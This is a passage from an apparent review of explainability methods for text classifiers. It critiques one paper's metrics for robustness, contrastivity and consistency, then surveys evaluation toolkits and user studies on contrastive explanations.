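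| Explainer | Change after edits (lower is better) | Contrastivity | Cross-model consistency | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.0092 | 0.5766 | 0.9895 | 0.9685 |
| SHAP | 0.2139 | 0.5448 | 0.9775 | 0.6625 |
| LRP | 0.9124 | 0.9371 | 0.9887 | 0.1984 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.3012 | 0.3942 | 0.9799 | 0.3133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0367 | 0.3641 | −0.9749 | 0.6497 |
| Attention | 0.0073 | 0.0384 | 0.9999 | 0.0653 |

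The results suggest a trade-off between contrastivity and robustness, but not a strict one. LRP was the most contrastive explainer and the least robust, and attention was the reverse, but LIME came second on both measures. The rank correlation between contrastivity and change after edits was 0.60 here, and on the same reviews it ranged from 0.20 for BERT-base to 0.83 for TinyBERT. With only six explainers, chance could easily produce correlations of this size.

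Comparing the smallest model, TinyBERT, with the largest, DeBERTa, gives better evidence against a general trade-off. On both datasets, all six explainers were less robust on DeBERTa than on TinyBERT, but only LRP was more contrastive. Input-times-gradient got worse on both properties on film reviews, with the change after edits rising from 0.11 to 0.30 and contrastivity falling from 0.75 to 0.39.

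All of this depends on whether the scores measure what their names suggest, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do. The robustness score, like the Lipschitz ratio, depends on the size of an explainer's numbers. If the attention weights in a text add up to 1, their absolute changes can add up to at most 2, so the largest possible average change is smaller for longer texts. A score of 0.0073 would be 84% of the maximum for a 230-word review, but only 7% of the maximum for a 20-word tweet. Without rescaling, the attention result could mean that the explanations were almost unchanged or almost completely different.

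LIME may benefit in the same way, since a single word in a long review usually has little effect on the probability. Burger and colleagues found that LIME's top words vary even when a film review doesn't change, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect robustness. LRP is at a disadvantage because it distributes a class score that can be much larger than 1.

The robustness formula also counts a missing word's entire attribution as a change, although Mersha and colleagues intend the formula to cover only words that appear in both texts. When "fine" replaces "superb", the exact attributions for the positive class get a robustness score of 0.67, averaged over the three weighted words. If the formula paired "fine" with "superb", the score would be 0.07.

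Attention scored up to 0.18 on contrastivity. If the test had compared explanations of the same text for two classes, the score should have been exactly zero, because attention weights don't depend on the target class. The test may instead have compared texts that the model had put in different classes, in which case some of every explainer's score comes from differences in wording.

There is no random baseline either. Random scores between 0 and 1 would have a divergence of about 0.5 in a long text, which is higher than the divergence of three of the six explainers on DeBERTa. Noise alone could create the apparent trade-off, because an explainer with large random errors gives scores that change more after an edit and also differ more between classes.

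The design of the cross-model test favours attention. Mersha and colleagues adapt the test from Atanasova and colleagues, but they compare the networks' attention weights instead of their activations. When the explanation is itself the attention weights, the test compares two nearly identical quantities, so a correlation of 0.9999 is almost guaranteed. *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, a companion paper, accurately describes the measure as alignment with the model's internal attention patterns.

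Mersha and colleagues conclude from the correlation of 0.9999 that attention gives identical explanations across all models. A correlation can't show this, because two networks could have very different attention weights and still have a correlation near 1. They also take Grad-CAM's −0.97 as a sign of instability, but random variation would give a value near zero. A strong negative correlation means that explanations became less alike, in a very regular way, as attention became more alike. One possible cause is a reversed sign, for instance from using a similarity for one list and a distance for the other.

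None of the four measures tests faithfulness. Agreement with people is a form of plausibility, and the sentiment dictionary would probably score well on it, along with robustness and contrastivity. Mersha and colleagues subtract the robustness score from 1, then average the four measures, and LIME comes first. For DeBERTa on film reviews, their formula gives 0.55 for LRP and 0.25 for Grad-CAM, but the paper lists 0.68 and 0.70. LIME still comes first when the averages are recalculated, partly because the experts' rankings count for a quarter of the total.

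### What the available software tests

A developer who wants to check both properties may have to write the tests. The *EvalxNLP* toolkit for text classifiers (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) has eight explainers and nine measures. Four measure faithfulness, three plausibility and two complexity (whether a few words have most of the importance). None tests consistency or contrastivity. Dhaini and colleagues plan to add robustness measures such as sensitivity, but they don't mention contrastivity.

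In the toolkit's demonstration on film reviews, DeepLIFT did best on faithfulness overall, integrated gradients on complexity and SHAP on plausibility, so the best method depends on the measure. A developer choosing among the three still wouldn't know whether their scores stay similar when a word is replaced with a synonym. A contrastivity test could also show whether explanations from guided backpropagation, which the toolkit includes, change as little with the class on text as they do on images. Two of the toolkit's three datasets have three classes, so they would suit such a test better than binary sentiment data.

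Among the other toolkits that Dhaini and colleagues describe, Captum offers 22 attribution methods but only two measures. One of them, sensitivity, tests consistency. AIX360 measures faithfulness and monotonicity, and M4 measures only faithfulness. Inseq, which is for models that generate text, has no built-in measures.

### Whether people benefit

There is little direct evidence on whether either property helps users. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from real AI systems. Only three considered contrastivity and three considered whether similar cases got similar explanations, while 33 evaluated understanding. Only four of the 82 used text, so any lesson for text classifiers is indirect.

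All three studies that considered contrastivity support it. Cabitza and colleagues asked people to rate heatmaps on X-ray images, and ratings of contrastivity correlated with ratings of usefulness. This is modest evidence, since someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything. In Lee, Siewiorek and Smailagic's study of rehabilitation, participants wanted contrastive explanations especially when a patient was on the "edge of two classes". Singla and colleagues, interpreting participants' comments, linked poor contrastivity to poor understanding.

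Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, also compared kinds of explanation for a medical image classifier. Counterfactual images, which show how an image would have to change for the classifier's decision to change, were the only kind that significantly improved radiology residents' understanding compared with no explanation. *GANterfactual* found that people without medical training were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual images than with heatmaps from LIME or LRP. It suggests this is because a heatmap shows which parts of the image the model relied on but leaves the user to work out why. However, being satisfied with an explanation is different from understanding it, and counterfactual images differ from heatmaps in more ways than contrastivity.

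The largest experiment, reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had 628 people choose exercises for others, with AI advice in four of its five conditions. Some saw an ordinary explanation of the AI's choice, while others saw that choice compared with a foil, the answer that a separate model predicted a typical person would give. The comparison improved people's own later decisions significantly more than the ordinary explanation did, and their accuracy while using the AI was no worse.

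A randomly chosen foil seemed to help less than a predicted one, but the difference was only marginally significant. In another condition, people answered first and then saw their own answer as the foil. They learned about as much as those who saw a predicted foil but felt less competent and less independent. The study measured only short-term learning, and a language model added common-sense knowledge to the explanations. The experiment therefore shows that a well-chosen contrast can teach people a task, which is different from showing them how a classifier works.

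Contrastive explanations don't always improve understanding. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which concerns software agents with explicit beliefs and goals, describes a driving study by Omeiza and colleagues. People who received contrastive explanations understood the vehicle no better than people who received ordinary "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

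There is even less evidence on consistency. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found two studies that asked users about it in questionnaires and one where it came up in the qualitative analysis. They do not list consistency among the properties that studies have linked to trust or usefulness. Users may rarely notice inconsistency, because someone who sees one explanation at a time has nothing to compare it with.

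Users notice whether an explanation contains what they expected. The review found 25 studies that considered this, and it links expected information to trust, confidence and usefulness. This makes it risky to rely on user ratings, because the sentiment dictionary would also meet people's expectations. Many of the studies were also small, with 16 participants or fewer in 21 of the 41 purely quantitative ones. Of the 33 that evaluated understanding, 17 relied only on people's reports of their own understanding, and only two used questionnaires to find out how people thought the model worked.
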